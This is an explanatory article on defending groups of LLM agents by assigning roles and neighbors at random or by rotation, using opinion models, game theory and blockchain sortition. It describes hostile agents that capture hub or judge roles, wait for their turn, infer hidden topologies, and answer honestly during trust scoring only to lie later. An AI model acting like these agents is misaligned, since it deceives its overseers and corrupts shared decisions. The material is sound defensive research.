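# Random and rotating assignment of roles and neighbors as a defense in groups of AI agents

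## Roles, positions and attackers in a group of agents

In a multi-agent system built on large language models, several programs, called agents, work on a task together by exchanging messages. Each agent runs a language model under its own instructions, and the group turns the agents' contributions into one result, for instance by majority vote or by letting a single agent decide. Agents rarely have equal influence on the result. An agent that relays everyone's messages or picks the final answer has more influence than one that only contributes, so an attacker who can identify that agent knows which one to compromise.

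One defense is to keep changing who holds which role or position. The group can draw its office-holders by lot, rotate the leader, change judges, or reshuffle who reads whose messages. Choosing office-holders by lot from a larger pool is called sortition. Ancient Athens used it, and courts still use it to select juries. Lotteries and rotation came into software with blockchains, which are ledgers maintained jointly by many computers whose operators do not trust one another. How much these methods protect a group of agents depends on what the group reassigns and how the attacker gets a place in it.

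### Six agents and a question

Suppose six agents, A to F, have to answer a multiple-choice question. Each writes an answer and a short argument. A collects what the others write and sends it to the whole group, and everyone revises. After a few rounds, A delivers the final answers to F, which picks the one that goes to the user. A is a hub, an agent through which most or all of the group's messages pass, and F is the judge.

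Four things in this group can be reassigned. One is the role of leader, where a role is any task or office that several of the agents could hold. The leader splits up the work, decides who speaks next, or makes the proposal the others vote on. A could lead as well as carry the messages, as the central agent does in systems with an orchestrator.

An attacker can also influence the verdict of the judge, F, without holding that role. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent in F's position consulted its peers and then decided alone, and its accuracy fell as misleading pressure from them grew. A role can also carry less power than its name suggests. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes systems that separate planners, executors and reviewers, and notes that a safety judgment may be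 only advisory when an agent later in the chain has the power to act.

An agent can also hold a seat on a committee, a subset of the agents that decides on behalf of all. Six agents can all vote, but having everyone vote takes a lot of resources in much larger groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a group of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, in the run-up to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

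Finally, the group can change an agent's neighbors, the agents whose messages it reads. The pattern of who can read whom is called the topology. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) compares three simple topologies. In a broadcast layout, every agent sees every message. In a ring, each agent sees only the messages of the two agents beside it. In a star, one central agent sees every message, and the others see only the central agent's messages. The six agents above form a star around A. If the group changed the star to a ring, A would lose most of its influence, even though its role would stay the same.

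### Why the seat matters apart from the agent in it

It would be natural to think that a hub is powerful because designers put their best model there. The mathematics of opinion change suggests otherwise. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, borrow a model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and apply it to groups in which every agent, the attacker included, has equal reasoning ability. In each round agent $i$ forms a new opinion $b_i$ from its own first belief $s_i$, its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbors:

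$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how strongly agent $i$ holds to its first belief, $\alpha_i$ is its inertia, and $w_{ij}$ is the attention it gives to neighbor $j$. The attacker has $\gamma=1$, so its opinion never changes. For every honest agent, $\psi$ is the share of its settled opinion that comes from its peers, and the remaining $1-\psi$ comes from its own first belief. Abedini and colleagues derive the attacker's share of the average final opinion in a group of $N$ agents, where $w$ is the attention that an honest reader gives to the attacker. The last column is calculated for a group of six in which honest agents have $\psi=1/2$ and attend equally to their five peers.

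| Attacker's place | Share of the outcome | $N=6$, $\psi=1/2$, $w=1/5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | $\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\psi$ | 58% |
| Any place, if all read all | $\frac{1}{N}+\frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N(1-\psi(1-w))}$ | 31% |
| Spoke of a star | $\frac{1}{N}+\frac{w\psi(1+(N-2)\psi)}{N(1-\psi^2(1-w))}$ | 23% |

An equal share would be 17%. The formula for the hub does not contain $w$ because the spokes read only the hub. With these numbers, an attacker in the all-to-all group would need two thirds of every peer's attention to control half of the outcome, and an attacker at a spoke could not control half even if the hub listened to nobody else. As $N$ grows and honest agents keep spreading their attention evenly, the attacker's share falls towards zero in every position except the hub, where it settles at $\psi$.

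However, Abedini and colleagues also prove that if the honest agents have no attachment to their first beliefs ($\gamma=0$), one agent that never changes its belief eventually converts everyone it can reach, and its position only affects how long that takes. Position therefore matters most in groups whose members hold on to their first beliefs to some degree, or stop talking early. The model is a simple linear one, but they report that it closely matches the exchanges of real language-model agents.

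Passaro and colleagues find a similar ordering with a different method. They simulate 10,000 agents whose choices follow those of four language models. The agents meet in pairs and try to say the same one of two words. Once the population has settled on a word, they plant agents that have no special skill and always say the other word, and look for the smallest fraction that overturns the convention in half of the runs. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median was 3% when the planted agents sat at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they sat at poorly connected positions. On a network with much more evenly spread connections, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%. This is a toy task, and the results varied widely between models and word pairs, but hub placement never needed more agents than random placement in any condition they tried.

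The evidence from live models is more limited and less clear. El Mir and colleagues had four agents play a game that pays best if all cooperate, and made one agent promise to cooperate and then defect. The other players cooperated in 13% of their choices when the liar was the hub of a star and in 28% when it was a spoke. The star layout itself may account for much of the low cooperation, since cooperation was only 24% with no liar present when the agents knew about the restricted layout.

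Researchers have suspected almost since the field began that agents at the top of a hierarchy influence the rest. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evil Geniuses*, attacked ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and technology officer. They found that once one agent dropped its safety rules, the others often followed, which they called a domino effect. They also found that attacks on the company-wide instructions, which they considered a higher level, succeeded more often than attacks on a single agent's role. This is early evidence about hierarchy, but it does not measure how much an attacker gains by controlling the chief executive.

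### The attacker who chooses and the attacker who is already inside

An outside attacker chooses which agent or agents to compromise. Of the six agents, it would choose A or F, not B. A planted agent is a hostile agent that is already a member and takes whatever position the assignment gives it. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Its external attacker tampers with prompts, infrastructure or communication channels. Its insider can do only what an ordinary member can, which is to read its neighbors' messages, write its own and declare its decisions. Like every member, the insider also knows the topology and the number of agents.

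Moving the roles around works by taking away the attacker's choice, and a planted agent never had one. The figures of Passaro and colleagues make a rough illustration. An attacker who can pick hubs needs 3% of the population, and one who must take seats as they come needs 16%. A random draw pushes the outside attacker from the first figure towards the second. The planted agents were at the second figure all along, and the draw does nothing to them. (The comparison is rough because the seats in that simulation stayed put once the experimenters had filled them.)

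Both threats can result in a Byzantine agent, the standard term for an agent that may deviate from the rules in any way, including lying and colluding. The term doesn't specify how the agent got its position, and neither do most classifications of attackers. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts adversaries by where their influence starts: outside the system, at the user's interface, in a member, or in shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the message router. A hostile member in that scheme could be a victim that somebody selected or an agent that was bad from the start, and these are different cases for a defense based on random assignment. An adversary in the infrastructure is a third case, because whoever controls the coordinator may be able to rig the assignment.

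An outside attacker is static if it picks its victims before the group draws the roles, and adaptive if it can pick them after seeing which agent holds which role. Experiments usually use static attackers. El Mir and colleagues, for instance, select the Byzantine agent at random at the start of each trial and keep the same one for all five rounds. An adaptive attacker is more dangerous, but it has to find and compromise a new judge before the judge's term ends. A term is the time an agent holds a role before the group reassigns it. A planted agent has no victims to pick, but it can wait for a particular role, for example by answering honestly for twenty rounds and lying in the one where it is the judge.

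### Four ways to fill a seat

What an attacker can know in advance depends on how the group fills its seats.

Under a fixed assignment, agent A is always the hub and agent F is always the judge, so an attacker who learns the layout once knows it from then on.

When a role rotates on a known schedule, it passes from F to A to B and so on. An attacker can still predict which agent will hold it at any future time, but the rotation limits how long one compromised agent can keep it.

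When assignment is random and announced, the next judge is chosen by lot and the name is published. Attackers can't know who the judge will be before the draw, but they can know during the judge's term.

If a random assignment stays secret until the holder acts, it hides the holder during the term as well. Each agent learns privately whether it has been chosen, and the others find out when the chosen agent delivers its verdict with a proof that it won the draw. This is possible with verifiable random functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random until the owner reveals them with a proof.

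Attackers may be able to infer a fixed assignment even if designers keep it secret. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) describes attacks that try to reconstruct a hidden topology using only queries and the system's responses, and proposes disguising the layout instead of changing it. Hubs seem especially hard to hide, since the inference attack in *WebWeaver* (2026) recovers star topologies more accurately than chains.

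The announced lottery is enough against a static attacker, which has to choose its target before the draw. If it can compromise one of the six agents, it has a one-in-six chance of hitting the judge. An adaptive attacker waits for the announcement, so the group has to use very short terms or keep the assignment secret. Secrecy works well for a judge, which can reveal its role and deliver the verdict in a single message, but poorly for a hub, which reveals its role to its neighbors with the first message it forwards. Under all four methods, a planted agent learns when its turn has come, and the rotating schedule guarantees it a turn.

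### What agent security has tried so far

Research on language-model agents has barely studied random or rotating assignment. Yang and colleagues sort the defenses in their survey into four groups. The first controls identity and authority, for example by checking credentials before an agent may delegate a task. The second adjusts trust and the structure of interaction, by giving less weight to doubtful members or changing who can influence whom. The third, a large group, detects suspicious agents and cuts them off. The fourth controls what information may flow between agents and stay in memory. They also discuss a small literature on where to concentrate limited defensive effort. They describe no defense that rotates roles, assigns them by lot or reshuffles neighbors at random. The only randomized technique they name is randomized smoothing, which they mention as a way to harden a system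 and which does not involve assigning roles or positions.

They also write that many studies keep membership, topology and roles fixed, and that role changes during a run are "less studied". Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 42 had fixed membership and the other two allowed new agents to be created only to a limited extent. This does not rule out the existence of such a defense. The survey lists several Byzantine agreement protocols under interaction structure, and protocols of that family often rotate a leader internally, so a work listed for another reason could include rotation.

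The methods most similar to random neighbor assignment change agents' neighbors deliberately. *TodyComm* (2026) rebuilds the communication graph each round using learned estimates of which agents are reliable. When it added connections in random order instead of the learned order, performance dropped at every attack rate tried. This doesn't test random reshuffling as a defense, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But it does suggest that when a group can tell which members are reliable, that information is a better basis for arranging connections than chance.

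Other defenses keep roles and positions fixed and monitor the agents. *BlindGuard* (2025) detects compromised agents and blocks their outgoing messages. In a star network, a compromised center can reach almost every agent, but it is easy to detect because its messages don't fit the rest of the group's discussion, and blocking it protects most of the other agents at once. The detector also wrongly flagged an honest center in a star, and blocking that agent stopped messages from circulating in the group. Still, when the hub is fixed, the defender as well as the attacker knows which agent to focus on, and a group that conceals which agents hold key roles gives up that advantage.

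## What an unpredictable assignment is worth against a targeted attack

### A game with one decisive seat

In a simple model, a group has $n$ agents, and one of them holds a position that decides the outcome, such as the judge F in the group of six. An attacker can compromise $t$ agents and wins if the holder is among them. If the same agent always holds the position and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can win with probability 1 by compromising that agent alone. If the group draws the holder uniformly at random after the attacker has chosen which agents to compromise, the attacker wins with probability $t/n$. With six agents, that is 17% for an attacker who can compromise one agent and 50% for an attacker who can compromise three.

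No other lottery does better than an even draw. Suppose the group draws agent $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attacker knows these probabilities. The attacker will compromise the $t$ agents most likely to be drawn, so its chance of winning is the sum of the $t$ largest $p_i$. That sum is at least $t/n$, because the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals $t/n$ only when the draw is even. The attacker can also guarantee itself a $t/n$ chance of winning, whatever the group does, by picking its victims at random. Game theorists call this minimax reasoning. Each side looks for the choice whose worst case is least bad, and here both worst cases give the attacker a $t/n$ chance of winning.

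The group can therefore publish its probabilities. Knowing that each of six agents has a one-in-six chance of becoming judge doesn't help an attacker who can't predict the draw.

The even draw is only best if all the agents are equally hard to compromise. Let an attack on agent $i$ work with probability $q_i$. An attacker with one attempt then goes for the agent with the largest $p_iq_i$, so the group should make that product the same for everyone, which means drawing each agent in proportion to $1/q_i$. Suppose attacks on F fail half the time and attacks on the other five always work. F should then get the seat in two draws out of seven and each of the others in one out of seven, which leaves the attacker a 14% chance instead of 17%. Giving F the seat permanently would raise the chance to 50%. The toughest agent deserves a bigger share of the lottery, but a group that makes it the permanent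 judge gives up most of the protection. (This leaves aside how good each agent is at judging, which is a separate cost of any lottery.)

The protection is also weaker when a group has more than one decisive position. The hub (A) and the judge (F) can each spoil the answer. If the group randomly draws two different agents for these roles, an attacker who targets one agent hits the hub or the judge a third of the time.

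### Weighted lotteries at an airport

Police forces have used this reasoning for years, with the sides reversed. They randomize where the guards stand, and the attacker tries to avoid the guards. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to choose which approach roads would get vehicle checkpoints. A few months later they also used it to assign dog patrols to terminals.

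The software treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a policy and the other observes it before responding. The policy can be a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. Pita and colleagues use a small example to explain the value of committing. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
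|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which gives it more whichever move the follower makes. The follower's best response is C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits openly to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower does better with D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader can do better still by committing to play A two thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent between C and D, and as long as it still picks D, the leader gets about 3.67 on average.

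The airport's roads lead to targets of different value, so the police want to cover some roads more often than others. If there are two checkpoints for three roads, and the third road leads to little of value, the software might cover both important roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Pita and colleagues compared such weighted schedules with even ones. On a typical Friday, three dog units on a weighted schedule gave the police a payoff of 1.37, while six units assigned evenly gave them −1.47. These payoffs are calculated within the game and depend on the values its builders chose. The field evidence is weaker. Police made several arrests at checkpoints the software had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring in weapons, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

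Before the software arrived, the police alternated checkpoints from day to day, so anyone who watched for a few days could predict the schedule. An attacker could likewise predict the next judge in a group of agents that passes the role from A to B to C. The software let officers override the draw. Pita and colleagues meant this for rare cases, because frequent overrides would undo the guarantee, and the software warned users who forced a very unlikely choice or forbade a very likely one. An operator who rejects the drawn judge whenever the result looks unwise would weaken a lottery among agents in the same way, because an attacker could learn which agents the operator tends to keep.

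### How much the hub is worth in practice

In the game, the attacker gains only from holding the decisive seat. In a discussion, a compromised agent in an ordinary seat can still persuade others, so a lottery should help less than $t/n$ suggests.

The experiments of Abedini and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much an unpredictable assignment helps against a targeted attack. Groups of six agents, one of them hostile, answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool fits a request. Each agent first answered alone, and the group then exchanged messages for ten rounds. The researchers gave the hostile agent a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own belief and rebut everyone else. They placed it at the hub of a star, at one of the five spokes, or in a group where every agent read all the others' messages. They repeated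 this with six language models and four behavioral profiles for the honest agents.

Abedini and colleagues' attack success rate measures how many agents the attacker converts, not how many trials it wins. On the questions that all the honest agents end up answering correctly when no attacker is present, it is the share of honest agents that begin with the correct answer and end with a wrong one. A rate of 0.3 could mean that the attacker converts a minority on every question, or that it converts everyone on some questions and nobody on the rest.

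The table lists these measured rates beside the shares calculated earlier from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, for six agents with $\psi=0.5$ and $w=0.2$. The last row is calculated from the rows for hub and spoke.

| Attacker's place | Honest agents converted (measured) | Share of the final opinion (model) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Any place, if all read all | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Spoke of a star | 0.24 | 0.23 |
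| Place in a star drawn by lot (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Suppose the group draws its hub once per task, after the attacker has chosen its victim. The victim becomes the hub in one task out of six and a spoke in the other five, so the expected rate is

$$\frac{0.65+5\times 0.24}{6}\approx 0.31.$$

This is arithmetic and not a measured result. Abedini and colleagues never drew the hub by lot, and the calculation assumes that agents trust a hub from a lottery as much as a permanent one. With that assumption, the lottery cuts the yield of a targeted attack by about half. It changes nothing in expectation for a planted agent whose place was already arbitrary, because that agent's average was 0.31 before the lottery as well. (The close match between the two columns is partly luck, since $\psi=0.5$ is an illustrative value and the columns measure different things.)

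Drawing the hub by lot halves the conversion rate rather than cutting it to a sixth, because a hostile agent still converts a quarter of its peers when it is a spoke. If $h$ is its conversion rate as the hub and $s$ its rate as a spoke, the average rate under a lottery is $s+(h-s)/n$, which cannot fall below $s$. The lottery does about as well as having no hub, since the rate was 0.33 when everyone read everyone. However, the damage is less even with a lottery, where one task in six goes badly, than without a hub, where every task is moderately affected.

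Random assignment should help more in larger groups. In the model, with $\psi=0.5$ and honest agents that spread their attention evenly, growing the group from six to twenty agents reduces a hostile hub's share of the final opinion only from 58% to 53%, but reduces the average share of a randomly placed hostile agent from 29% to 9%. Abedini and colleagues experimented with groups of four to eight, too narrow a range to test this. They did find that larger groups generally resisted better and that a hostile hub kept its advantage.

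Averages can also mislead if the group acts on whichever opinion has more than half the weight. In the model, a hostile hub controls more than half once $\psi$ exceeds $(N-2)/(2(N-1))$, which is 0.4 for six agents. At $\psi=0.5$, then, a hostile hub controls the result, but a hostile spoke does not. The lottery therefore reduces the attacker's chance of control from certainty to one in six, which is the $t/n$ of the simple game.

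The experiments probably understate what a deliberate attacker could do from the center, because the hostile agent did not know the topology and so could not know that it was the hub. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much larger effect in Puppeteer, a system in which a central controller directs the other agents. Without an attack, the system answered 84.3% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One hostile agent in an ordinary position lowered this to 77.8%, and a hostile controller lowered it to 13.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If any of five agents, one of them hostile, could do the controller's job and the group drew one at random for each question, the expected score would be $(13.7+4\times 77.8)/5$, or about 65%. That assumption is doubtful, because a controller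 built for its task is not interchangeable with the agents it directs.

Some attackers need many seats instead of one. In word-choice simulations by Passaro and colleagues, the median number of agents an attacker needed on the most uneven network was about six times as high when the attacker had to take random seats instead of hubs. The mean only slightly more than doubled, from 9% to 21% of the population, so in some conditions even an attack on the hubs required a large share of the agents.

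### Many draws give a planted agent its turn

A single draw per task leaves a planted agent where it was. Frequent draws change its prospects, and sometimes for the better. If six agents draw a new leader in every round, the planted agent leads in at least one of ten rounds with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10}\approx 84\%.$$

By the fourth round, the planted agent is more likely than not to have led already. If the group had drawn one leader and kept it for all ten rounds, the planted agent would have had only a 17% chance of leading. Under both arrangements, it leads for about 1.7 rounds on average. Redrawing the leader therefore replaces a small chance that the planted agent leads throughout with a high chance that it leads briefly.

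Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many turns the planted agent needs to do harm. The table gives the chance that one planted agent among six gets enough turns in ten rounds.

| Rounds in office needed | One draw for all ten rounds | New draw every round | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| At least 3 | 17% | 22% | 0% |
| At least 5 | 17% | 1.5% | 0% |

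If a bad agent can do its damage in a single turn as leader, by sending a payment, deleting files or publishing a secret, changing leaders makes things worse, and a fixed rotation is the worst choice. If the agent needs to lead for half of the rounds, redrawing the leader almost eliminates the risk. If harm grows in proportion to time as leader, the method of assignment makes no difference on average. Rotation therefore helps only where harm grows faster than time as leader and the group can undo what a bad leader did in a short term.

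Damage to agents' opinions can be partly undone. Suppose honest agents follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model with $\gamma=1/3$ and $\alpha=1/2$, which gives $\psi=1/2$. One round under a hostile hub moves a spoke's opinion a third of the way to the attacker's, and no number of rounds would move it more than half of the way, so a single round does two thirds of the possible damage. After an honest agent takes over as hub, the shift the attacker caused shrinks by at least a third every round, because each agent keeps returning to its own first belief. In a ten-round task, damage from the second round has mostly faded by the end, but damage from the tenth carries over fully into the answer. Drawing a new hub every round gives the planted agent a one-in-six chance of being hub in that last round, the same chance as a single draw for the whole task. If honest agents have no attachment to their first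 beliefs, the damage stays.

An outside attacker can also benefit from frequent draws, because the one-in-six protection holds only for a single draw. If the attacker compromises B before the first round and B stays compromised, B is in the same situation as a planted agent and has an 84% chance of leading within ten rounds. In a group of 100 agents, that chance falls to about 10%.

Changing the holder of a role only when the group sees something suspicious may not help, because the successor may also be hostile. If three of six agents are hostile and the group replaces one of them with a random other member, the replacement is hostile with a probability of 40%. *MIRROR* (2026) raises the same difficulty for message routes. Its method sends each message between agents by several routes and accepts the version that most of them deliver. The paper also considers retiring routes that disagree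 with the majority, but this only helps if the replacement route lies outside the compromised group. An honest route that fails briefly also looks exactly like a hostile one, so ordinary faults would gradually use up the supply of good routes. A persistent attacker would justify such rotation, but nobody is known to have demonstrated one against language-model agents.

Unpredictability can still be useful against planted agents if the group randomizes its inspections, as the airport police do, rather than its roles. Abedini and colleagues tested a defense in which the system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers and tells the other agents how far to trust it. In one version, the owner scored ten warm-up questions and then froze the scores. An attacker that answered those questions honestly and lied afterwards did far better than an ordinary attacker did against a group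 with no defense. With GPT-OSS-120B, its conversion rate was 0.95, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary attacker. When the owner kept checking a random fifth of the later questions, the rate fell to 0.15. Across the five models tested, this attacker's conversion rate was 0.46 to 0.95 against frozen scores and 0.08 to 0.36 against scores with random checks. The experiments did not include checks at regular, predictable intervals, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from randomness and how much from continuing to check. The method also needs a supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows.

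### A race between the attacker and the term

Suppose an adaptive attacker needs a time $d$ to compromise an agent after seeing it take the role, and a term lasts $L$. The holder is then under the attacker's control for at most the fraction

$$1-\frac{d}{L}$$

of the term, and not at all if $d$ is as long as $L$ or longer. With an attack that takes 20 minutes, a term of one hour leaves the attacker in control for up to two thirds of it. A term of 25 minutes leaves it a fifth, and a term of 20 minutes leaves it nothing.

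A published schedule removes this protection, because the attacker can start early and finish by the time the term begins. Shorter notice removes part of it. If the attacker learns the holder's name a time $a$ in advance, where $a \le d$, the fraction rises to $1-(d-a)/L$. For the 20-minute attacker, ten minutes' notice of a one-hour term would raise the fraction from 67% to 83%.

For language-model agents, $d$ may be very short. An attacker who can hijack an agent through text it reads may need only the time it takes to deliver one message, and most of the delay then comes from finding out which agent to address. Hiding a fixed layout is not an adequate substitute for changing it. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who has compromised a single ordinary agent can infer much of the topology.

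The bound also assumes that each holder is clean when its term begins. An attacker that needs two full terms to compromise an agent is too slow to catch any holder in office, but it can attack agents whether or not they hold the role. If its victims stay compromised, it gains one agent every two terms and controls three of the six after six terms. The lottery then puts a compromised agent in office half the time, and the share keeps rising until the attacker controls all six after twelve terms. Short terms only slow this attacker unless the group also cleans its agents, for example by restarting them from a known good state.

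The group can also randomize when it restarts its agents to clean them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzes "stealthy takeover", a contest in which an attacker and a defender can each seize a resource at any moment. Seizing it takes effort, and each side wants to hold it for as much of the time as possible. An attacker who knows that the group restarts its agents every midnight can strike just after midnight and keep its victim for almost a day, without wasting an attempt. If the group restarts them at random times with the same average frequency, the attacker has to make attempts on agents it still controls or leave some agents clean for a while. Random timing only helps against an attacker who can't tell when it has lost an agent, because one who notices at once can strike again.

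A group can avoid much of this guessing by restarting the incoming holder at the handover. Every term then begins with an agent free of any earlier compromise, and the bound $1-d/L$ applies again to outside attackers who learn the holder's name only at the draw. A restart doesn't help against a planted agent, because the supposedly good state it restarts from was hostile from the beginning.

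## Making a draw that nobody can predict or rig

An even lottery protects a group only if the attacker can neither foresee the result nor influence it. The simplest arrangement is a small program outside the group that draws the roles. It keeps a secret random number, the seed $s$, and in round $r$ it gives the judge's role to agent number

$$j = H(s\,\|\,r) \bmod n.$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The expression $s\,\|\,r$ means the seed followed by the round number, and the agents are numbered from 0 to $n-1$. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can only guess the result of the draw.

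This gives the group a fixed central position again. An attacker who reads the seed can compute every future judge, and one who can alter the program can choose the judge directly. But the program is easier to defend than a permanent judge like agent F. It contains no language model and reads no messages, so hostile text can't influence it, and it is short enough for a person to check line by line.

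Outsiders may also distrust the operator. The operator can publish a hash of the seed before the first round and the seed itself after the last one, so anyone can recompute the draws. This proves that the operator didn't switch seeds halfway, but not that it chose the seed fairly. An operator with six agents could pick the judge of each of the first five rounds by trying about 7,776 seeds on average, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The group can prevent this by combining the seed with a number that nobody knew when the operator published the hash. Blockchains have no operator to trust, so their members have to produce such numbers together.

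### Why a language model should not do the drawing

Language models are bad at choosing at random, which is a problem if a designer asks one of the agents to pick the next judge that way. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) tested models as random number generators and found that they avoid certain values. The skew remained even at very high temperature, a setting that evens out the odds between a model's possible next words. Newer versions of the models had the same underlying bias as older ones. People are biased too. In a survey of 200,000 people that the paper cites, they favored numbers containing a 7.

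*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models tend to pick 42 when asked for a random number, probably because it is so common in training data. The most powerful models can produce reasonably random numbers by calling a tool or working through the steps of a random number generator, but weaker models don't follow instructions to do this properly. Working through the steps also takes a lot of computation, and the model must track the generator's internal state between draws. The paper suggests giving the model an external sampler that stores this state.

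The bias may also depend on the model's task. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures it in models that grade other models' work. The method is to request a random score in 100 different wordings and record how likely the model is to give each number. A second version puts the grading instructions before the request to account for possible differences between tasks.

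A preference for certain agents would have the same effect as a preference for certain numbers. If a model picks agent C as judge in 40% of its draws, an attacker who notices can compromise C and control the judge 40% of the time, instead of the 17% expected from a fair draw. An attacker could also try to persuade the model to choose a particular agent. An external sampler doesn't fully solve the problem if the model can ignore the result or ask for another one. Having ordinary software call the sampler and assign the role directly is safer.

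### A lottery that each member runs for itself

*ALGORAND* (Chen and Micali, 2016) describes a blockchain in which each member runs the lottery privately on its own computer, without a central program to make the draw. The winners then announce themselves. Chen and Micali call this method cryptographic sortition.

Algorand draws its leaders from a seed that the choice of payments doesn't affect. If it computed the next leader from the latest block of payments instead, the current leader, who assembles that block, could keep changing a payment until the next leader was an accomplice. Chen and Micali point out that an attacker with a thousandth of the money could make every leader hostile this way by trying about a thousand versions of each block.

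Each member has a secret key and a matching public key. The member uses its secret key to run a verifiable random function (VRF), which takes an input and returns an output and a proof. The output depends only on the secret key and the input, so a member can't get a better result by running the function again. To anyone without the secret key, the output looks random. Other members can use the proof and the public key to check that the output was computed correctly.

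Korkmaz, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues (2021), in *Dandelion*, who built a faster variant of Algorand, describe the draw in detail. If all $n$ members have equal weight and the group wants $\tau$ winners on average, it works like this:

1. Every member reads the current seed from the latest block. The seed is public.
2. Each member privately computes $\mathrm{VRF}_{sk}(\text{seed}\,\|\,\text{role})$, where $sk$ is its secret key. Including the role in the input gives every role its own draw.
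3. The member scales its output to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below $\tau/n$, the member has won.
4. A winner does its job and sends the result together with the proof. The others check the proof against its public key and ignore messages from anyone who didn't win.
5. A member that proposes a block also computes $\mathrm{VRF}_{sk}(\text{seed}\,\|\,\text{round number})$ and includes it. If the group adopts the block, this becomes the next seed.

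Members must choose their keys well before they know the seed. Otherwise a hostile member could try keys until one produced a next seed it liked.

Suppose the six agents use this method to choose a judge, with a threshold of one sixth. C gets 0.09 and the others all get more than 0.17. Only C knows that it has won, because nobody else can compute its output. C writes its verdict and sends it with the proof, so the others learn from the same message who the judge is and what it decided.

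Because the draws are independent, a round can have no winner or several. With six agents and a threshold of one sixth, the chance is 33% that nobody wins, 40% that one agent wins and 26% that several do. Algorand sets its threshold so that several members usually win the right to propose a block, and then ranks them by their VRF outputs. According to Korkmaz and colleagues, winners first send a message of about 200 bytes with their proof and rank, so that the others can ignore lower-ranked proposals before the much larger blocks arrive. If the best block doesn't arrive within about a minute, the group continues with an empty one. The six agents could likewise raise their threshold to one half, which would cut the chance of having no winner to 1.6%. Each winner would then have to hear from the others before it knew whether it was the judge.

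Chen and Micali assume that the attacker can take over any member instantly but never controls a third or more of the money. Such an attacker can compromise the leader as soon as the leader speaks, but by then the proposal is on its way to everyone and the leader's job is done. Agreeing on the proposal takes several steps, so Algorand draws a new committee for each one. Members of one committee pass no private information to the next, and compromising a member that has already voted doesn't give the attacker a seat on the next committee. This works for agents that can do their job from the public record alone, such as a judge that reads the discussion and gives a verdict, but not for a leader that has to build up a plan over ten rounds.

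If the attacker takes over C after the verdict, it can still use C's key to sign a second, contradictory verdict for the same round, with an equally valid proof. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) calls this key reuse. To guard against it, each member in Algorand uses a short-lived key and erases it before sending the message. The paper notes that secure erasure is hard to guarantee in real software. Its own protocol makes each additional vote take time, by requiring a long calculation that more processors can't speed up.

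Another approach makes a member's eligibility depend on the value it votes for, so a member eligible to vote for one value is rarely eligible to vote for another. This works for yes-or-no decisions, but when there are many possible values, an attacker can try them one by one until its own members win the draw for one of them.

### The last member to reveal

Members can also produce a seed together through commit-and-reveal. Each member picks a random number and publishes the number's hash as a commitment. Once all the commitments are in, the members reveal their numbers and combine them into a seed. No member can change its number after seeing the others, and the seed is random as long as at least one member picked its number at random.

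The weakness is that the last member to reveal knows the result before anyone else and can refuse to reveal. It can therefore choose between the seed that includes its number and the seed that doesn't. If a random seed favors the attacker with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ seeds does so with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p=0.2$, a choice between two seeds raises the attacker's chance to 0.36. An attacker who controls the last two reveals can choose among four seeds, which gives it a chance of 0.59. In general, an attacker who controls the last $k$ reveals can choose among $2^k$ seeds.

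Ethereum creates its seed in a similar way, with a mechanism called RANDAO. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long, and assigns every slot to one member, called a validator, who may add a block. The block must contain the validator's signature on the epoch number, and the protocol mixes a hash of that signature into the seed. Each validator has only one valid signature per epoch, so it needs no separate commitment. It can only publish its block or skip the slot and lose the reward. The seed at the end of the epoch determines who gets the slots in a later epoch.

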